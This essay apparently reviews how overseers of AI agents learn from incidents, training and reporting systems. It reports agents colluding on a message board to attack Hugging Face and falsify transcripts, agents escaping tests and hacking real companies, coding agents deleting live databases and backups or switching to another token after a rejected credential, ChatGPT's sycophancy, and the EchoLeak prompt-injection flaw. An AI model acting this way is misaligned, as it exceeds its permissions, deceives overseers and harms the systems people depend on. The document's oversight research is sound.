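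The investigation was originally planned to last two days. Cotra says the team discovered the efforts to falsify transcripts on its second-to-last day, so a report written after two days would have left them out. Readers might then have taken the omission as evidence that the agents had hidden nothing. When a short investigation does not mention a problem, readers should ask whether the investigators had time to look for it.

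Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the specific instructions it had given the agents. The METR–Redwood report fills this gap by describing instructions that told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI had told them to succeed by any means, as a reader might otherwise suspect.

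### What the incident implies for other agents

Unlike most incident reports, these contain enough information for a rough exposure count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments. If it launched 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The overall rate would badly mislead an overseer whose agents are already in contact with each other. The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 attackers should not be counted as independent failures.

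The type of task also mattered. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. A task in this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board, and agents presumably reason for longer on tasks they can't solve, so these figures don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of longer reasoning. In practice, an overseer could combine the two into one warning sign by watching for agents that keep working on a task without making progress.

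Overseers of released products should expect this kind of failure less often. When OpenAI later tested the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI ran this test itself, and even if the figure is right, a product can have so many users that some risk remains. With a hundredfold reduction, a failure that happened once in 100 runs would happen once in 10,000, or 100 times in a million.

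### Which belief was false in smaller cases

Reports on smaller incidents are shorter, but they can be just as useful if they make clear which belief was wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable, and withdrew it within days. In a post-mortem in May, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its usual tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

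The overseers wrongly believed that good test results and user approval were enough to justify the release. User approval was especially weak evidence here because people may well prefer answers that flatter them. Overseers can learn from this case to take a tester's vague unease more seriously when no test covers what is bothering the tester.

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. In its post-mortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models. Its tests had not shown the decline clearly, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems.

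In this case, the company wrongly believed that its internal tests would reveal any decline users could notice. The faults affected users in different ways, so their complaints looked inconsistent and were easier to dismiss. Overseers at other companies can learn from this that a model's behavior can change even when its name and version stay the same. They would get some warning by rerunning a fixed set of their company's own tasks every week.

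The two accounts of how a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database suggest that its overseers were wrong about different things. In one, the agent misinterpreted its task, and someone who read only that would probably write clearer instructions or choose a better model. In the founder's account, they were wrong about what the access token could do, and the remedy is to check other tokens. The agent also deleted backups, so anyone who had counted on them to limit the damage was wrong too. The founder was not a neutral witness, but readers can check their own tokens' permissions without deciding whom to believe.

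In another case, the company and the press disagree about what went wrong. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the previous December. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon attributed the disruption to user error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem.

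Both accounts could be true, because an agent can choose a drastic action and an engineer's permissions can allow it to go through. The newspaper's account suggests that overseers were wrong to expect a proportionate fix from Kiro, so they should be more careful with it and perhaps with similar agents. But Amazon's account suggests that they were wrong to think the engineer's access was properly limited, so they should check permissions and can keep their opinion of the agent. Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in the second conclusion, while outsiders cannot question the newspaper's sources. A log of what the agent proposed and what the engineer approved would help settle the matter. Until one is public, narrower permissions make sense on either account, but readers should be cautious about adding the case to a count of agent failures.

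### Counting the readers who change their minds

Case reports can show that someone held a false belief and how the mistake came to light, but not how often reports correct such beliefs in other people. Newton published a change of mind, but someone who read the same findings without changing their mind would have had little reason to write about it. If 1,000 overseers read the METR–Redwood report and five wrote that it had changed their minds, the number whose minds it changed could be five or 800. Companies also choose which incidents to write about, and may prefer those they have already found a remedy for.

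Experiments in which people read accident reports can compare groups of readers, but they have mostly used accidents other than AI incidents. An organisation could collect better evidence from its own staff with little effort. Overseers could write down what they think happened in an AI incident, why the system did it and whether their own system could do the same, both before and after reading the report. Comparing their answers would show which beliefs had changed. Checking their agents' permissions a month later would show whether they had acted on those changes.

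## Trials of training and feedback for overseers

If overseers still hold a false belief after reading about an incident, their organisation can try to correct it through practice and feedback. It can stage the failure in an exercise, plant known failures in daily work, tell people where the system fails, or show them how its answers turned out. Researchers have tried all of these, but mostly with systems much simpler than a coding agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of AI oversight use artificial tasks in which people verify outputs. A method that helps someone judge a picture may not help an engineer follow an agent through 50 steps.

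### Practising on failures

In failure-exposure training, people use a system in a simulator while it fails in ways the trainer has chosen. The Berlin laboratory that ran the life-support experiments tried this with wrong diagnoses in an experiment with 24 participants. It later tried it with missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that both times, people checked more carefully for the kind of failure they had practised on, but not for the other.

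The gap can last beyond the training day. In another experiment, people who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses when tested a week later.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every automated function and the ways each can fail. A coding agent can propose a harmful command, report success after a failure, or give the wrong reason for what it did. An engineer who has practised only on harmful commands may keep believing the agent's reports, so each type of failure needs its own exercise.

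The exercises are short. In the missed-alarm experiment, they took three 20-minute units, but the students had already spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. Without that skill, they could have done little when they suspected that the aid had missed a fault. Trainers also have to make failures frequent enough to occur within an hour. The aid missed two faults in ten during training, and an overseer who took that as the real failure rate would check far too much afterwards, so trainers should also tell overseers the real rate.

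Training can reduce errors without eliminating them. Even after exposure to missed alarms, 18.2% of students overlooked the next one. This is consistent with the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to make omission and commission errors when an aid is imperfect, and that the bias affects experts and teams too.

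The review also attributes the bias partly to attention, which explains why more checking has limited value. In the missed-alarm experiment, students who caught the final wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. This suggests that exercises should get people to open more readings, though that wouldn't prevent every mistake, since about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Because 74% of students followed it, an exercise that made everyone open all the necessary readings would still have left at least 15% making the mistake (0.74 × 0.2).

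To help that group, an exercise has to make people absorb the information they open. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, an engineer could write down which database a command will affect before reading the agent's description of it. This takes time, so it is better kept for a few dangerous kinds of action than used for every request.

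### Planting known failures in everyday work

Airports have used seeded tests on a large scale for years. Software called threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners know the software is running. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

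Airports do this partly because real bombs are extremely rare, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. The tests let screeners see simulated threats more often and give them regular feedback. They also let airports measure how often screeners detect threats, which real threats are too rare to show.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a pass rate of about 85% instead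 of 79%.

The evidence that the tests improve detection is weaker. Detection of projected images rose over the four years, until many screeners were close to the maximum score. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations and had no comparison group working without the tests. Screeners also detected a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a screener who scores 90% on the tests may catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

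Staff can also learn to recognize test images by their flaws. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners examine 600 such images, with and without the added item. Odd angles, which appeared in almost one image in six, made threats easier to detect, while items that seemed to pass through others made no clear difference. They estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. This suggests that odd angles raise test scores only slightly, but the experiment did not test whether screeners who look for them become worse at finding real bombs.

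Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the feedback shows that the software added nothing to it. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the AI output that people review. A missed canary could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's test with planted commands shows that this is feasible for approval requests. A team could run a similar test continuously if its software blocked the planted command whatever the reviewer decided. After the decision, the software would reveal the plant and point to the evidence in the log that should have given it away. It would then show the real request for a fresh decision, as the airport software does.

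The airport images show that a planted command must fit the task around it. A command to delete a customer table in the middle of a spelling correction would teach reviewers to look for absurd commands. Commands drawn from the organisation's own incidents and near misses would be more realistic. The tests should also include harmless requests that look alarming, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Airport projection systems of the kind in the study record no usable rate of false alarms, so they can't identify a screener who flags everything.

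Scoring individuals reliably takes many tests. At the airport, about 100 tests per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people, at least in the earlier years. Reaching 80%, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for someone, took an average of 214 tests. If tests were planted in 2.9% of requests, the rate at the airport, an engineer who reviews 50 requests a day would need about 69 working days to complete 100 tests and 148 days to complete 214. Most teams would do better to pool the results and use them to judge their procedures.

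Pooling also reduces the main drawback for the people being monitored. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start aiming for a good score. An engineer who fears losing a bonus has a reason to refuse anything unusual, or to warn colleagues about that week's planted case.

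### Telling overseers where the model fails

An organisation can describe a system's weaknesses to people instead of letting them discover the weaknesses themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online participants. Each classified 30 items of one kind, which were either hotel reviews (real or fake), satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a warning on ten of the items, such as a note that the AI was 20% accurate for that type. The AI's answers were scripted to be right for 95% of the ordinary items, but for only 40% of one difficult type and 20% of another.

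On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on satellite images, which people already classified about 90% correctly without help. The warnings did not produce a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy over the AI's answers alone on any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

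The warnings helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, but people who also saw the warnings did not. For the hotel reviews, the warnings did not help on the difficult types. There were only two possible answers, so if the AI was right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. Participants apparently did not make that inference, or did not trust it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the warnings weren't actionable enough, since participants were told that the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it. For the engineer, "this agent is unreliable after a rejected credential" would be less useful than "after a rejected credential, check which token the agent is using".

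Cabrera and colleagues also attribute some of the improvement to people relying more on the AI where there was no warning. This reliance was appropriate in the experiment because the AI was very accurate on those items. It would be dangerous if the list of weaknesses were incomplete, as a list based on past incidents always is. The warnings had no detectable effect on how much participants said they trusted the AI, so a survey of trust would not have revealed any increase in reliance.

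*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an automated method for finding where people misjudge when to rely on an AI. The method first records how well people do a task alone and when they choose to use the AI. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words and refines the description by comparing cases inside the group with similar ones outside it. People learn the resulting rules in a short course before they start work.

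The course raised accuracy by 5.2% when people detected traffic lights in noisy images. It had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions from a standard AI test, and showing people the recommendations without the course made them perform worse. The experiments don't establish why, but the rules may be easier to apply to images, where a person can see that a scene is dark or blurred, than to questions, where recognising the type of question may take as much knowledge as answering it.

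In earlier work by the same group, people had to describe an AI's weak areas themselves, and only half did so correctly. That half performed significantly better afterwards. This supports giving people a correct description, though that half may also have been better at the task to begin with.

Descriptions are easy to display but can take a lot of work to produce. The automated method needs two rounds of data from people, and it considers only groups that make up at least a set share of all cases. If an agent has a credential rejected in 20 of 5,000 tasks, those tasks are 0.4% of the total and may be too small a group to qualify. For rare and serious failures, an incident report is probably a better source. Descriptions also go out of date, so Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new ones with each model update.

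### Feedback that arrives late or not at all

People might also learn where a system fails just by seeing how its answers turn out. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, which reports two experiments with 1,511 participants in all. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also got an explanation of the AI's estimate, some learned the actual outcome after each couple, and some got both.

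The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. If someone starts at 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the person moves to 50%, they have moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5. Moving to 70% gives a weight of 1.5, and moving to 30% gives −0.5.

Feedback on outcomes raised the weight people gave the AI's estimates more reliably than explanations did, but neither improved accuracy much. This was partly because feedback made some people overshoot the AI's estimate and others move away from it. When people had followed the AI and then learned that their own first estimate was better, they trusted the AI much less on the next couples and often moved in the opposite direction. A single outcome is weak evidence of an estimate's quality, because couples correctly given a 70% chance of wanting another date will still decline three times in ten. Feedback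 would probably help more if it combined many cases, for example by showing how often couples given about 70% wanted another date.

Displays of the AI's confidence can help if people get enough feedback to interpret them. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, fewer than 15% of participants failed to learn how confidence related to accuracy, except in the group for which high confidence meant low accuracy. But the AI was wrong half the time, so each person saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would take 25,000 tasks to produce that many. An organisation should use its own logs to count how often "90% confident" answers were right and display that figure, rather than leave each overseer to work out what the label means.

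Both experiments gave feedback immediately, so they can't show what helps when feedback comes weeks later. The naval game in which players corrected the wrong part of their plan suggests that delay makes it harder to know what to learn. As a precaution, overseers can record what they expect to happen, and why, when they approve an important action. Once they know the outcome, they can compare it with what they believed at the time.

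Partial feedback causes a different problem, because an overseer hears about only some outcomes. Suppose an engineer approves 900 commands, of which 12 are harmful, and refuses 100, of which 80 are harmless. If customers complain about only three of the harmful commands, the engineer will estimate that 0.3% of approved commands are harmful, when the true rate is 1.3%. The engineer will probably never learn that most of the refusals were unnecessary.

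Investigating a random sample would correct only the second mistake. A check of 50 refused commands would find about 40 harmless ones, but a check of 50 approved commands would probably find no harmful ones. Random checks can therefore reveal needless refusals with little effort, but seeded tests provide much more feedback on rare failures to block harmful commands for the same effort.

### From the deletion to a repeated exercise

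These methods can be combined after an incident, such as the one in which the agent deleted a live table when a test system rejected its credential. Its overseers had falsely believed that it stops and asks when something blocks it. In the logs, it did so 19 times out of 20.

The engineer's organisation could build a scenario in a safe copy of its systems. During a clean-up, a test system rejects the agent's credential. The agent finds another token and asks to delete a table that it describes as temporary. The log shows which token it is using. In a harmless version, the agent has permission to use the second token and the table really is temporary. The two versions look almost the same, so an overseer can tell them apart only by checking the token and the table.

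Suppose 12 overseers each face five dangerous and 15 harmless versions, spread through a month of ordinary work. Six of them, chosen at random, then do an exercise in which they learn the exposure count (20 rejections in 5,000 tasks, with one deletion), practise on new versions, and see after each decision what they would have found in the log. The other six do the exercise later. In the following month, all 12 face five dangerous and 15 harmless versions again.

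| Overseers | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All 12, before the exercise | 15 of 60 (25%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| The six who did the exercise | 21 of 30 (70%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| The six who had not yet done it | 9 of 30 (30%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |

The exercise more than doubled detection, but it also made overseers refuse more of both the dangerous and the harmless requests. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′, which is z(share of dangerous requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Overseers who did the exercise scored 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.37 (calculated from unrounded values), and the others scored −0.52 + 1.59 = 1.07. The exercise made overseers somewhat better at telling the dangerous versions from the harmless ones, and much more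 cautious.

Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on where overseers apply it. The agent would make about 18 dangerous requests in 200 tasks with a rejected credential, at an estimated failure rate of 9%. After the exercise, overseers would stop about seven more of these requests, saving some $72,000 at $10,000 each. They would also needlessly refuse about 26 more requests, costing about $500 at $20 each. But for every 200 tasks with a rejected credential, there are almost 50,000 other tasks. If overseers became equally cautious about those, they would needlessly refuse about 7,200 more requests, at a cost of $144,000. The monthly test should therefore also include ordinary requests, to check whether the caution has spread.

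With only six people in each group, one very careful engineer could account for much of the difference, so the organisation should look at individual results before it credits the exercise. If each test takes two minutes, a month of 240 tests takes only eight hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of building realistic scenarios.

After each model update, the organisation should first run the agent through the scenario without overseers. If the new version behaves properly in all 50 of 50 runs, the uniform-prior estimate of its failure rate is 1.9%, but anything up to about 5.7% remains plausible, which is too uncertain to end the exercise. After 500 runs without a failure, the estimate falls to 0.2%, and the warning about rejected credentials may then do more harm than good by causing needless refusals. The organisation should also retest the overseers, because they may keep acting on the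 old warning after the agent has changed.

### Training people or limiting the system

A serious objection to all of this is that no amount of training will make human attention good enough, so safety should depend mainly on limits on what the system can do. Airport screeners are about the best case for training. They are certified, usually rotate between positions about every 20 minutes, and face an average of 345 planted threats every half-year. They still missed 21% of the covert tests. If overseers did as well, and an agent made a dangerous request in 9.1% of tasks with a rejected credential, about 1.9% of those tasks would still end in a wrong deletion. Removing the token's permission to delete would prevent all the deletions that depend on that token, even if the engineer was tired.

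Adding a second reviewer wouldn't fully solve the problem. If two reviewers each missed 21% independently, together they would miss only 4.4%. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias affects teams too, and two people who read the same reassuring summary are likely to miss the same things.

Overseers may also become less skilled as systems improve. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge and argue, in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer", that AI agents have the same effect.

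Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that overseers need much better support. Agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every harmful sequence of actions in advance, and someone has to judge the unlisted ones as they arise. Developers now leave most of that judgment to users, who get a stream of requests and little help in understanding them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses and questions before consequential actions, and to let people review related changes together. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, to stop rewarding sheer output, and to make sure the person approving an action doesn't benefit from its approval.

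They add that neglecting overseers could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they treat a tired reviewer's quick approval as a sign of success, models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful review. Limits on access wouldn't correct this training signal. Seeded tests might help, since a developer could give less weight to approvals from sessions in which the reviewer missed a planted error.

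The evidence for support is weaker than the evidence against relying on attention. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that combines ideas from several fields with some new ones, and they call for others to evaluate these ideas. Some of their evidence that AI use erodes judgement comes from developers' own accounts and from a study of brain activity during essay writing, and neither shows that overseers' detection rates fall over months of work. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so users might switch them off.

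The two positions overlap more than they seem to, because Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include limits on what an agent may do without approval. They see these limits as a way to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a week and 950 are edits that anyone can undo, letting those through without review leaves 50 to read properly. Automated checks could reject some of the 50 before anyone sees them.

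Limits also depend on what people know, since someone has to realise that a token is too powerful before restricting it. OpenAI's staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but its agents had a new message board a day after evaluations resumed. Strict limits can also make an agent much less useful, because an agent that cannot change live data cannot repair it.

The airport figures support limiting the agent over training its overseers for actions that an organisation can name in advance and could not undo, such as deleting live tables. Training is more useful for decisions that permissions can't settle, such as whether an agent's plan will do what the customer asked. When an engineer misses a deletion they should have caught, the first question is whether the agent needed permission to make it. If it did, the organisation still needs the exercise, and the detection rate from its seeded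 tests shows how much harm will get through anyway.

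## Whether incident reporting systems bring lessons to overseers

Training can spread a lesson within the organisation where the deletion happened, but engineers at other companies may have given their agents equally powerful tokens. They could learn about the deletion from a public database, a government body or the company that sells the agent, but few of these channels reach overseers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives examples of uses for incident reports: improving systems, finding new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurers. These uses could all protect overseers indirectly, but none involves telling them what to check.

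### What public databases can pass on

The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted to do for AI what shared accident records had done for flying. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. Each entry groups the reports, mostly from the press, about one event and lists who developed the system, who used it and whom it allegedly harmed. Anyone can submit a report for the editors to review, but a handful of people have submitted hundreds each, almost all in English. One of these submitters told the researchers that they stopped searching for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The database therefore reflects what journalists find newsworthy and what a few volunteers have time to look for.

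Press reports usually leave out the technical detail needed to avoid the same failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites two self-driving accidents involving the same vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause. A safety driver who read the two entries would not know which situation to watch for.

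Even a short entry can be useful if it includes what triggered the incident. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) has a two-sentence, AI-generated summary that combines incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It mentions that agents escaped from security tests and hacked other companies, but not how they did it. By contrast, an entry on the AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations* page describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company because its web domain matched that of a fictional target. Anyone who runs such evaluations can learn from this description to give fictional targets domains that no real company can own.

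Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to fill the gaps by tagging official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this tag, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest were mostly reactions from victims and lawmakers, or comments that companies gave when journalists or regulators asked. For example, when an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. In the five volunteered statements, the companies promised to learn but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. Companies sometimes publish more than this, as the post-mortems from OpenAI and Anthropic show, so the count of five covers only what the editors found and tagged.

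People can learn much more from public accounts of incidents that draw on an official investigation. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Macrae examined the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car and identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Macrae could do this because transport investigators had published detailed findings, which do not exist for most incidents in the database.

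*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work to argue that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Someone also has to analyse it. The paper notes that people disagree about what the reports are for. A researcher looking for trends needs every report to use the same categories, while an investigator needs detailed logs. An overseer needs to know what set off the failure and what to do about it, which may fit in a paragraph.

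### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that help investigators explain an agent's failure. Each would help them answer a different question about the deletion.

| Information | What it includes | What it could show about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside information, the agent's reasoning and its actions | The agent looked for another token straight after a system rejected its credential |
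| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, records of changes and a way to rerun the system | A recent update had made the agent less likely to stop and ask |
| Tool information | What each tool can do, how the agent gained access to it and any errors | The token could delete live tables as well as read them |

Without this information, even a well-publicised failure can remain partly unexplained. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues point out that public accounts do not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An overseer who knew which had happened would have a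 better idea of what other material to keep away from a similar assistant.

The logs may also be gone before anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have the companies keep nothing. If a customer noticed a missing table after six weeks, the developer might no longer have a record of the agent's reasoning. The paper recommends keeping logs longer when an agent has access to risky tools or does risky work.

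Their framework is incomplete, at least for teaching overseers, because it has no category for what the person who approved the action saw or believed. It sorts causes into the agent's design, the conditions it worked in, and its errors in observing, understanding, deciding and acting. An investigator could follow it closely, explain why the agent chose the wrong token and never ask why the engineer thought the command was safe. The aviation scheme that the paper cites as a model does include unsafe supervision. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's reporting framework has categories for overreliance and human error, but ticking one of them would not show what false belief led to the error. A report could record that belief by describing what the approval screen displayed and what the engineer expected the command to do.

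### Whom the law requires companies to tell

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but all of them direct the reports to governments or to other companies.

| Law | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, which informs the European Commission | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | 2 August 2026 |
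| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | The state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

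An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed the European dates when it came into force in July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. According to ComplexDiscovery, systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, and duties that the amendment did not move kept their 2026 date. Those duties appear to include the one in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can enforce Article 73 before those rules apply. The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

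None of these reporting duties requires anyone to tell overseers at other organisations. The human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act come closest. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article creates a duty to tell overseers about failures elsewhere, though a lawyer could argue that overseers do not understand a system's limitations if nobody has told them about a serious one. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must correct it and, where applicable, inform the organisations that use it. That warning might reach only a compliance officer, and a system can fail without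 breaking any rule.

Staff training might also teach overseers the lessons of incidents, but the European Union has weakened the duty to provide it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, they now have to take measures to support that understanding. An employer could presumably do this with a general course that doesn't cover incidents.

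The reports are also designed for officials. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust as the aims of Article 73. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the draft template covers what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a later report. An authority could rewrite this information as a warning to overseers, but someone would have to assign the authority that task.

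The engineer's deletion would probably trigger none of these duties. A general coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk in Europe. California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and some deception by a model that materially increases such risks. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identifies a similar gap for serious incidents during testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

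Near misses mostly fall outside these laws too. The European definition requires harm, while the American one includes deception that has not harmed anyone. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses involving AI. If the agent had deleted only an unused copy of the table, its overseers would have had no reason under any of these laws to write a report.

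### How aviation reaches its crews

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots of the danger but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send it confidential reports about anything unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA has no power to punish them, and its analysts remove names before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

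NASA then alerts organisations that can remove a hazard, such as an airport with a confusing sign, and publishes a monthly bulletin for crews called *CALLBACK*. The bulletin quotes people on what they expected, what they noticed and when they realised their mistake. Pilots can therefore learn why a mistaken belief seemed reasonable at the time, which entries in AI incident databases rarely explain.

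There is less evidence that the bulletins prevent accidents than the system's reputation might suggest. Richards and colleagues note that shared databases get much of the credit for safer commercial flying, but their example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose specialists investigate accidents in depth. Aircraft and training also improved over the same decades. Soon after the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, so a later fall in crashes of that kind cannot show how much the bulletins contributed. The number of reports doesn't measure the bulletins' effect either, because it also depends on how willing people are to report.

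A company that sells a coding agent could test its own bulletins much more easily. It could warn a random half of its customers about powerful tokens a month before the rest, then compare how many tokens each half restricted.

Several features of aviation incident reporting would be hard to copy. Pilots hold licences, so the regulator knows who they are and can offer them protection from a penalty they fear. Nobody keeps a list of the people who approve AI agents' commands, and most of them have no licence to lose. Pilots usually notice when they nearly crash, while an overseer may never find out that an agent made a mistake. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a warning about one can remain useful for years, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within months.

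Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. Once a pilot's name is removed from a report, little is left to identify them among many thousands of others. If only four companies could have had an incident, a reader guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time, and a description of the model might identify the company.

Unlike aviation, software also lets a vendor display a warning at the moment it matters, such as when an agent asks to use a different token after a system has rejected its credential. This would reach overseers who never read bulletins. But the warning would have to be specific, because in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people did not always know what to do after learning that an AI was probably wrong.

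### METR's 44 incidents

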